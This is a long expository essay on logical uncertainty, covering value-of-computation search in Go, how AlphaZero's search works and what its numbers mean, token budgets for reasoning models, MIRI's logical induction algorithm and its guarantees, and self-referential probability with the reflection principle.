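The usual search methods in Go did not use this theory. Programs judged a move by simulating many games from it, and they chose which moves to simulate with a rule called UCT. UCT applies UCB1, a rule for gamblers choosing between slot machines, at each position in the search tree. UCB1 gives higher scores to machines with a high average payout, but adds a bonus for those the gambler has rarely tried. As Hay and colleagues point out, a gambler loses real money on bad machines, whereas a simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win. UCT therefore checks weak-looking moves too rarely, and it has no rule for when to stop simulating.

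In tests with 25 options, their own policies did better than UCB1. They then modified a strong Go program, Pachi, to use the value of information when choosing among its immediate moves, and played it against the UCT version on a 9×9 board. The modified version won 64% of the games when each side had 10,000 simulations per move. This was its best result after they had tried several stopping thresholds, and its advantage was smaller with much larger or smaller budgets. UCT still controlled the search deeper in the tree, because they had no better method for that part.

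The Go version also didn't use calibrated probabilities. Hay and colleagues had no reliable ones for the values of Go moves, so they used an upper limit on the chance that more simulations would change the ranking. For a move that has had n simulations and whose average is d below the leader's, the limit is 2 × exp(−1.37 × d² × n). With n = 1,000, this is about 2 in a million for d = 0.1, but above 1, and therefore uninformative, for d = 0.02. The formula deliberately overestimates the chance, but the program still won most of its games.

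### How AlphaZero searches

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, later described AlphaGo as "really all about logical uncertainty", since it has to estimate the results of game-tree computations that would take too long to finish.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a value v and a prior. The value estimates the game's result, where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is 1. The prior is a set of numbers, adding up to 1, that indicates which moves deserve attention.

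The search runs many simulations from the current position, 800 per move during training. In each simulation, the program moves down the tree by choosing the move a with the highest score. *AlphaViT* (2024) gives the formula as

Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here, s is the position, Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(s,a) is the prior. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts the visits to the move, and C sets how much the program explores. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages and counts along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

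Suppose C is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 79 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a prior of 0.5, so A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/80 = 0.1625. It has tried move B only 9 times, with an average of 0.02 and a prior of 0.2, so B scores 0.02 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.22. The program tries B next, even though A has the higher average, because it has tried B so little. B's bonus, the second term in its score, shrinks with every visit, so the search soon returns to A unless B's average improves.

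Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and AlphaZero didn't lose any. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. This is good evidence for the behavioural claim.

AlphaZero is weak evidence that designers need a theory of how to choose what to compute. Its exploration bonus grows with the square root of the number of visits, much faster than the bonus in UCB1. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes this as a heuristic departure that researchers justified only in hindsight. The formula also scores each move without considering the values of the other moves, and Hay and colleagues' example shows that such a formula can't be optimal in general. AlphaZero doesn't use the value of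 computation to decide when to stop searching, either. In training, it ran the same number of simulations for every move.

### Which of these numbers are probabilities

The value v comes closest to a probability of a logical fact. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go, estimated its probability of winning. Training penalised the squared difference between the estimate and the actual result. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the program wins a fraction q of games from some type of position, the average penalty for an estimate v is

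q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when v = q, so training does push the estimates towards calibration.

However, it calibrates them to the results of the program's games against itself, which may differ from those of perfect play. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that chess is a draw with best play, but AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games as White against Stockfish and only 3 of its 50 as Black. A well-calibrated forecast of actual games should therefore favour White at the start, even if the starting position is a draw. One can still call v an estimate of a logical fact about the program, though not about perfect play, because once the program and its random numbers are fixed, it could compute the result of its game against itself by playing on.

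In chess, v is an expected result rather than a probability, so a value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Training also gives little reason to trust v in positions unlike those in the training games, which a search can easily reach by trying bad moves. Silver and colleagues measured how well AlphaZero played, which doesn't show how well calibrated v was.

The prior looks more like a probability, but training pushes it to match the share of visits each move gets in the search, so it predicts the result of the program's own longer computation rather than the probability that a move is best. If two moves both win by force, the visits may split evenly between them, and the prior then approaches 50% for each, although both are certainly best. The visit shares don't measure confidence either, so 90% of the visits doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. *Monte-Carlo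 Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets the shares as an approximate compromise between choosing the highest-valued moves and staying close to the prior.

### How long a language model should think

A similar choice arises with reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. More working often helps, but every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money. Companies usually leave part of this decision to the user. *Exstill* (2026) reports that increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Whether the extra tokens are worth it depends on the question, and using a single setting for all questions wastes tokens on the easy ones.

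One can also train the model to decide when to keep reasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that takes its reward almost directly from Russell and Wefald. The reward for a piece of reasoning is the increase in the logarithm of the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty per token. Suppose the penalty for 500 tokens is 0.5. If 500 tokens of reasoning raise the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, which exceeds the penalty. If they raise it from 90% to 99%, the gain is only about 0.10, which doesn't. Models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) also reports large savings in computation that varied with the problem, at roughly the same accuracy. Such a model can learn when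 to keep reasoning without estimating the value of doing so, because that calculation is part of the training procedure.

The results are worse when several problems share one budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showing the points for each question and fixing the number of tokens for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. The points for a question had almost no effect on how much the models worked on it. On the 10-question exams, the questions they chose to work on were no better a use of tokens than a random selection. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model also failed when given each one alone with a much larger budget.

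In one version of the exam, the easy questions were worth the most. Putting the hard questions first instead of last cut the scores of the two strongest models, both from the DeepSeek-V4 family, by 16 to 19 points on average. Telling models to plan their budget made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't direct it to the more valuable questions. Fan and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, but their results count against a broad version of the behavioural claim, since the models they tested can solve hard mathematics problems but divide their effort among them badly.

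A program built around the model can do part of this job. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly chooses what to work on next. The agent beat the ordinary arrangement in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. Its assessments of its work were also more reliable than the stated confidence of the component doing the work. So explicit decisions about computation can help, and a system's stated confidence may be a poor basis for them.

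### Playing well with incoherent numbers

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored positions with a formula built from features chosen by human experts. The score is in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. It isn't a probability, but it can serve some of the same purposes, such as deciding when to resign. In the match, Stockfish resigned after ten consecutive moves at −900 centipawns, and AlphaZero resigned when its estimated win rate fell to 5%.

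Basic alpha-beta search only compares scores to find the highest or lowest, so any change that preserves their order leaves the chosen move the same. If the scores were well-calibrated probabilities, squaring them all would ruin the calibration without changing any moves. Real engines add shortcuts that depend on the size of the differences between scores, and AlphaZero averages its values, so calibration could matter more to them. But programs of Stockfish's type were already playing better than any human, which makes it hard to argue that strong play requires calibrated probabilities.

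Alpha-beta search isn't coherent either, if we read its scores as probabilities. Suppose a player has two moves, and each has a 50% chance of being a forced win. The position is a win if either move is. If the two chances are independent, the probability of a win is 75%. If the moves win or fail together, it is 50%, and if exactly one of them must win, it is 100%. Alpha-beta search takes the higher of the two numbers, so it gets 50% in all three cases. To do better, a program would need information about how the moves are related, which is much more than a separate estimate for each.

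This can matter in certain kinds of game tree, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Applications of logical uncertainty* pointed to this "search pathology" and argued that it must come from updating incorrectly on the evidence, since a proper probabilistic reasoner shouldn't do worse by learning more. That is a fair argument for coherence in those games, but in chess, Stockfish got stronger with more time despite combining its scores in this way.

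Another commenter on the post wrote that every search problem in AI is an instance of logical uncertainty. The post's author agreed, but replied that this doesn't mean one has to represent the uncertainty with probability theory. Chess and Go support both points. The best programs depend on graded estimates of facts they haven't computed, and act sensibly on them. These estimates needn't be coherent, and in some programs they needn't be calibrated. The estimates are also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network AlphaZero trained for chess can't play Go well. Even within chess, AlphaZero's network only evaluates positions and moves. It gives no probability for the sentence "White can force mate within 20 moves", or for the sentence "these two positions have the same result with best play".

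## A program that gives every mathematical sentence a probability

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016 can give a probability to any sentence of arithmetic, which AlphaZero's network cannot do. They proved that its probabilities eventually have many of the properties one would want, and they call such a reasoner a logical inductor. The program is far too slow for practical use, but it settled an old question by showing that such probabilities are possible. Several earlier attempts had suggested that they might not be.

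### Earlier attempts

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a way to define probabilities by building a theory at random. A process draws one sentence after another, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict the ones it already has. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. These probabilities are coherent, and a program can compute approximations that converge to them. But as the example of prg(7) showed, coherence in the limit guarantees very little about the approximations at any finite stage.

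Marcus Hutter and three colleagues (2013) wanted probabilities that also generalise from examples. Their assignment meets Gaifman's condition that a reasoner's confidence in a claim of the form "for every x, …" should approach 100% as the reasoner checks more and more instances and all of them hold. But Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can approximate the assignment.

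A rough argument for this starts with a program that never stops. For each x, PA can prove that the program is still running at step x, so a coherent assignment gives each of these sentences probability 1. Gaifman's condition then gives probability 1 to "this program never stops", even if PA can't prove it. Applying the condition repeatedly, to sentences with more and more layers of "for every", gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can correctly decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, even if it can revise each answer many times before settling on it.

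Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, asked instead what a program should answer when it has little time. Their test uses a sequence of numbers that begins with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and mathematicians have proved that a fraction log₁₀ 2 of the powers of 3, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1. So unless there is a shortcut, the sensible probability that a late number in the sequence begins with a 1 is 30.1%. A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities approach this figure.

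A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so there is also a general version. It covers every sequence of sentences whose pattern of truth and falsehood no short, fast program can distinguish from flips of a biased coin. Suppose a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences, and a fraction r of its first m picks are true. The sequence counts as coin-like with probability p only if r differs from p by less than c × k × √(log log m) / √m, where c is a constant for the whole sequence. Real coin flips stay within a limit of this form with probability 1.

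To pass the general version, a program has to work out which other sentences are similar to the given one in relevant ways. The algorithm in the 2015 paper uses short programs to define possible groups of similar sentences. Among the sentences in a group that it has already settled, it counts how many are true. It also looks for subgroups where the frequency of true sentences is different. Its answer is roughly the probability most consistent with these comparisons. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm passes, but they didn't know whether any algorithm could both pass and give probabilities that are coherent in the limit.

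The same difficulty remained in early 2016, when MIRI had separate methods for logical relationships and for frequencies. An agent may well need both. In MIRI's example, an agent is choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a dataset. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, which is a frequency, but running both to find out which is faster this time would take longer than just picking one. It should also see that "quicksort is faster here" and "mergesort is faster here" can't both be true, which is a logical relationship. MIRI's researchers found that the methods for one problem didn't seem to help with the other. Later that year, logical induction solved both with a single requirement.

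### Prices and traders

A logical inductor starts with a slow, reliable source of theorems. In the standard example, by day n the source has released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor aims to give good probabilities to sentences long before the source gets to them. Each day it writes out a finite list of sentences with their probabilities, and any sentence not on the list is treated as having probability 0.

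As in the betting argument, these probabilities are prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence 30%, programs called traders can buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. On day n, a trader can respond to all the prices up to and including that day's. It must also be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n.

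The requirement is that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains, and both halves of this have an exact meaning. Call a world plausible on day n if it marks every sentence true or false, respects the words "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the theorems released so far. A plausible world can still contain contradictions that the source hasn't exposed. In any world W, a trader's holdings have a definite value, which is its cash plus $1 for each share it owns in a sentence that W marks true, minus $1 for each such share it has sold. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the trader's trades on each day. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

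{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader can profit under this definition even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears among the theorems, at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat these purchases at a profit forever.

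### What happens to a price of 15%

Now suppose the market prices claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. The digits must be too far along for traders to compute in time. A program can compute the nth digit of π in a time that grows like a modest power of n, so an efficient trader could compute that digit on day n, and the market's price would have to approach the right answer. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask on day n about the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too large to write out.

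A trader who sells one share a day receives 15 cents for it and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the average gain is 15 − 10 = 5 cents a share. Yet this trader doesn't exploit the market, because the possible loss keeps growing. The theorems that settle the digits arrive extremely late, so unsettled sales pile up. After 1,000 of them, there is a plausible world in which all 1,000 digits are 7s. In that world the trader has taken in $150 and owes $1,000, a loss of $850.

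The trader can solve this by selling one share and waiting for the theorem that settles it before selling the next. It then never has more than 85 cents at risk on open sales. The waits may be very long, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. An unlucky run of 7s can put the trader behind for a while, but in the long run the sales earn an average of 5 cents each. A thousand of them bring in about $50, and the total grows without limit. A market that stays at 15% is therefore not a logical inductor.

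A market that keeps returning to 15% also loses money, because the trader can wait for the days when the price is too high and sell then. Selling gains the trader 1 cent a share at a price of 11%, and buying gains 1 cent a share at 9%. The market avoids all of these losses only if the day-n price of the nth claim approaches 10% as n grows. The price of each claim still eventually goes to 0 or 1, once its digit is known.

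This result requires that a tenth of the digits be 7s, both overall and within every infinite selection of digits that an efficient method could make, including methods that look at the market's prices. The condition has to cover selections because the patient trader sells only some of the shares, and its profit depends on how often those particular digits are 7s. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition.

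### How to find the prices

Showing that a good market exists is harder than showing that it would have certain properties, because the algorithm has to set today's prices while allowing for how traders will respond to them.

Some traders would make a solution impossible. For example, a trader might buy a share when the price is below 50 cents and sell a share when it is 50 cents or more. No price would keep that trader out of the market. (A sentence about its own market price can cause the same problem.) Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices, which in effect prevents traders from seeing prices with perfect precision. A permitted version might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order smoothly in between, reaching zero at 50 cents.

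With continuous traders, the algorithm can look for prices that survive a certain adjustment. It takes the price of each sentence, adds the number of shares that the trader wants to buy at the current prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, price + shares ordered))

For example, suppose that a trader orders 2 × (0.60 − price) shares of a sentence. At a price of 0.30 it wants 0.6 of a share, and the adjustment moves the price to 0.90. At 0.60 it wants nothing, and the price stays put. With many sentences, the orders for one can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is still some set of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. (The theorem applies to any continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions.)

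The trader can't gain at these prices. Because the adjustment leaves them unchanged, any sentence the trader still buys must already cost $1, and a share bought at $1 never makes a profit. Any sentence it still sells must be priced at $0, so selling can't make a profit either. The algorithm only approximates these prices. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, these gains total less than $1.

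The method so far handles only one trader, so the last step is to merge all the efficient traders into one. The algorithm goes through a list that contains every efficient trader and admits the first n of them by day n. It gives each trader separate accounts with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. In each account, it shrinks any order that could push losses beyond the budget in some plausible world, and it stops trading if the budget is gone. It then multiplies trader k's trades in the account with budget $b by 2^−(k+b) and adds up the trades from all the accounts. Garrabrant and colleagues call the combined trader the trading firm. Each day, the algorithm chooses prices that keep the firm from gaining.

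The scaled losses of all the accounts together never exceed $2, and the firm's total gains stay below $1. Suppose trader 3 has a budget of $4 and its trades have a weight of 1/128. If its winnings reached $384, the firm's share would be $3. The other accounts could lose at most $2, so the firm would be at least $1 ahead, which contradicts the limit on its gains. In general, trader k with budget b can win less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit can be huge, but it is finite, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

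No part of this process has to understand arithmetic. The algorithm receives a stream of statements such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and the traders look for mistakes in the prices. If φ costs 20 cents and "not φ" costs 50 cents, a trader can profit by buying both, whatever φ means. Another trader might use no logic and count how often sentences of a certain type turn out true. Both kinds of trader are on the list, so one requirement can produce both kinds of learning, which MIRI had found hard to combine.

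### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices come to reflect patterns among theorems. Suppose an efficient program can write out theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, one after another. The price of φₙ on day n then approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorems are very hard to prove. For example, suppose the program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this as a general rule. PA can still prove each instance, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", by running the program. If running it on input n takes until day f(n), then for large enough n the price of the instance is already high on day n, however much later f(n) is. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences cheaply and profit when they were proved.

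Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the situation of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove.

Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences. In the example, the sum of the day-n prices of "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" approaches $1 as n grows, even while the prices don't indicate which of the three is true. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches $3. The same holds for any linear equation or inequality between the truth values of sentences, provided that an efficient program can write out the sequence of relationships and the coefficients stay within a fixed bound.

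In the limit, the prices are fully coherent. Each sentence's price converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it low and sell it high. Provable sentences converge to 1, disprovable ones to 0, and sentences that PA can't settle to values strictly in between. To see why the last kind can't fall to 0, suppose a trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and since PA can't refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1.

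The logical inductor also violates Gaifman's condition here. If a program runs forever but PA can't prove that it does, the probability of "this program never stops" settles below 1, however many steps anyone checks.

The results on calibration need more conditions. Take an efficiently written sequence of sentences that PA can decide, and look at those with a price between, say, 79% and 81% on their own day. Suppose there are infinitely many of them. If the fraction that are true settles down as the sequence goes on, it settles between 79% and 81%. If it never settles down, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps coming back to that range, or arbitrarily close to it. (In the exact statement, sentences near the edges of the range count only partially, to keep everything continuous.)

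Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the fraction of true sentences never settles. The first sentence says that a certain remote digit of π is even. The next 10 sentences all say this about a second digit, the next 100 about a third digit, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each new sentence. But the sentences in a block are either all true or all false, and by the end of any long block they make up about 90% of all the sentences so far. A reasoner who always gives 50% can therefore find that at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and later that at most about 10% are.

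The guarantee is stronger if the reasoner gets timely feedback. Suppose an efficient method uses the market's prices to select sentences, and a program can find out whether the earlier ones are true before the market prices the next one. Then the average difference between price and truth value over that selection goes to zero. This is a better guarantee than calibration alone, because a reasoner can improve its calibration by cheating. If too few of its 80% claims are coming true, it can give 80% to some claims it is sure are true.

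### The seventeen requirements

Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty, so they have tended to list properties that a good reasoner should have and see which are compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such properties from the literature.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Does the logical inductor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A program can produce the probabilities and refine them | Yes |
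| Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, they obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| Approximate coherence | They roughly respect logical relationships before the answers are in | Yes |
| Learning frequencies | With nothing better to go on, they match how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| Calibration | About a fraction p of the claims at probability p are true | Yes |
| Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof | Yes |
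| Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list keeps some probability | Yes |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, it predicts data at least as well as an ideal of induction due to Ray Solomonoff | Yes |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| Introspection | It has accurate probabilities for claims about its own probabilities | Yes |
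| Self-trust | It expects its later probabilities to be better than its present ones | Yes |
| Approximate inexploitability | No practical betting strategy makes a sure profit from it | Yes |
| Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in "for every x" approaches certainty as all the instances check out | No |
| Efficiency | It is fast enough to use | No |
| Decision rationality | It concentrates on claims that matter to a decision | No |
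| Counterpossible questions | It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gains support by explaining facts that were already familiar | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of these requirements, computability and inexploitability, and the other ten it meets follow as theorems. They see this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the betting argument supports ordinary probability theory. Their view seems fair, although a "yes" in the table often means only that the property holds eventually. They accept that there is room to disagree about how well the algorithm meets such requirements.

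### How long is eventually?

The criterion places no limits on what happens in any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero, including the price of 1+1=2, on day 23 or even on each of the first billion days.

The paper's particular algorithm does limit how much each trader can win, but the limits are very loose. By the bound above, the 1,000th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, could win up to about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. If this were the trader selling remote digits at a profit of 5 cents a share, the bound would allow more than 10³⁰² sales. The algorithm may do far better in practice, and an earlier trader may correct the price first, but the proof guarantees neither.

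No program can compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day by which a logical inductor's price for the theorem will come within that margin of $1 and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable in PA, by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so for some small margin it misses the deadline, which shows that there is no proof. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

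The algorithm is also wasteful, since it finds its probabilities by brute-force search, and it can't choose what to compute. Someone who urgently needs a probability for one sentence about a chess position can't direct the algorithm to look for evidence about that sentence. Choosing what to compute was most of the problem for the chess and Go programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent. So even if someone could run it, its probability for a conjecture would come with little explanation.

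Corfield raised a related objection in the comments on Yuan's article. He thought that how mathematicians come to a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture is one of the most interesting parts of the subject, and that they do this largely by spotting analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If efficient programs can write out two lists of hard sentences, and the nth sentence on one list is usually true when the nth sentence on the other is, the inductor's prices will come to reflect this. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real mathematical analogies take the form of two matching lists.

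Benson-Tilsen also answered more generally that if human mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably carry it out, and a trader could use it. The market's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This is correct if the procedure can be run efficiently, but it shows only that a large enough list of traders would include one that makes these guesses, and does not explain how mathematicians make them.

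### Theories with narrower aims

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a different theory at about the same time, which they call optimal polynomial-time estimators. It starts with a class of questions and a rule for choosing among them at random, such as "choose a random number with n digits and ask whether it has an even number of prime factors". An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time program has a lower average squared error, except by an amount that shrinks quickly as the questions get larger. Minimizing squared error moves the answers towards the true frequencies, as it did in AlphaZero's training. The definition uses no market or stream of theorems, and its advantage over logical induction is that it compares programs on questions of a given size. But its guarantee is an average over a specified class of questions, so it doesn't determine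 what probability to give to the Riemann hypothesis.

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of bounded inductive rationality in 2023 that is about choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward for taking it. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose options deliver the predicted rewards. Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that such an agent learns to value a lottery at its average payout, even if the result depends on something that only looks random, such as a remote digit of π. It would learn that a ticket paying $1 if the digit is a 7 is worth about 10 cents. This requires an estimate of the reward for the option it chooses, but not a probability for every sentence of arithmetic.

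### What an existence proof can settle

Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can assign probabilities to all mathematical sentences and eventually get both the relationships and the frequencies right. This was far from obvious after Sawin and Demski's impossibility result. It also answers the worry, raised by Savage's puzzle about betting on π, that relaxing probability theory for limited thinkers would always end in paradox.

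The proof applies to a reasoner that must quote a price for every sentence and trade with anyone at that price. Such a reasoner loses unlimited money if its prices fail to improve. Most agents have no such obligation and can turn down a bet on a remote digit of π without losing anything, so the proof does not show that a capable agent must have a probability for every mathematical sentence.

A defender of the representational claim could reply that every action is an implicit bet, as with the trays under the box. But this covers only the claims that affect what the agent does, and an agent of the kind Oesterheld and his co-authors describe can handle those with estimates of reward. These estimates are still graded numbers that have to match how things turn out, so the example supports the weaker claim that an agent needs good estimates for the choices it faces.

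A further problem for the argument from exploitation is that the logical induction criterion constrains an agent only in the limit. Any finite record of an agent's probabilities, however foolish, could be the start of a logical inductor or of a market that some trader exploits. The criterion therefore can't distinguish a capable agent from an incapable one by what they have done so far. A proof that capable agents need coherent and calibrated probabilities would have to show that an agent without them loses something within a definite time, even when it is free to refuse bets.

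## An agent with beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and some of those sentences are about the inductor. PA can describe any program, including the one that computes these probabilities, so "the inductor's probability for φ on day 100 is above 70%" is a sentence of arithmetic that also gets a probability. Any agent that models itself closely will have beliefs about its own beliefs. They raise a difficulty that doesn't arise with π or chess, because the agent's opinion of a sentence can affect whether the sentence is true.

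An example is the sentence L, which says "the probability this agent gives L is below one half".

### How arithmetic can express L

Arithmetic has no phrase for "this sentence", but the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to do without one. Give a code number to every sentence, and to every formula with a blank in it. Filling in a blank is then a mechanical operation on numbers, which PA can describe. Let sub(k) be the code of the sentence one gets by taking the formula with code k and writing the number k in its blank. Now consider this formula:

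the agent's probability for the sentence with code sub(__) is below one half

The formula has a code of its own, say d. Writing d in the blank gives a complete sentence:

the agent's probability for the sentence with code sub(d) is below one half

By definition, sub(d) is the code of the sentence one gets by writing d in the blank of formula d, which is the sentence above. So that sentence is about its own probability, which makes it L. Logicians call this construction the diagonal lemma, and it works for any property the language can express. PA can already express the agent's probabilities if a program computes them, and otherwise one can add a symbol for them to the language.

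### Why every answer seems wrong

L is true if the agent gives it a probability below one half, such as 0.4, and false if the agent gives it exactly one half or more, such as 0.6.

An agent can reasonably be 40% sure of something true. But if it also knows its own probabilities exactly, no probability it gives L is stable. If it knows it gives L 0.4, it can deduce that L is true, and should then give it 1. If it knows it gives L 0.5 or more, it can deduce that L is false, and should then give it 0.

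The agent is also at a permanent disadvantage to an onlooker who can read its probability for L. Under squared error, the agent gets a penalty of 0.36 for giving either 0.4 or 0.6, and its lowest possible penalty is 0.25, for giving exactly 0.5. The onlooker can tell from the agent's probability whether L is true, and so can get a penalty of zero.

An agent with only yes-or-no beliefs has the same problem with the sentence B, "this agent does not believe B". If it believes B and knows that it does, it can deduce that B is false. If it doesn't believe B and knows that it doesn't, it can deduce that B is true.

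These puzzles are related to a theorem Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. He proved that a language as strong as arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it had a formula that held of each sentence exactly when the sentence was true, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it wasn't, which is a contradiction.

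MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. The more popular one uses a tower of languages, each able to define truth only for the languages below it. The other accepts that sentences like G are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. The draft objects that a language with undefined sentences has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that there is no limit on how many are. Many of the undefined sentences will be ones that matter to someone interested in self-reference, not just contrived paradoxes.

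### Self-knowledge with a little slack

The draft was by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of MIRI), Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and became the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their idea was to let a language describe its own probabilities instead of its own truth. Write P(φ) for the probability the agent actually gives φ, and put quotation marks around statements in the agent's own language. Exact self-knowledge would mean that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

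if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") = 1

The sentence L makes this impossible for a coherent agent. If P(L) is 0.5, for instance, setting a and b both to 0.5 makes the agent certain that its probability is exactly one half. It is then certain that L is false and has to give it 0. The four proposed a slightly weaker requirement, called the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

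The intervals are now open, meaning that they leave out their endpoints. The agent still can't give L a probability of 0.4, because it would then be certain that this probability was between 0.3 and 0.45, and so certain of L. The same argument rules out 0.6. But at 0.5, the agent is certain only that its probability is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. Every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers both above and below 0.5, so none of these certainties settles L, and the agent can give L a probability of exactly 0.5 without contradiction.

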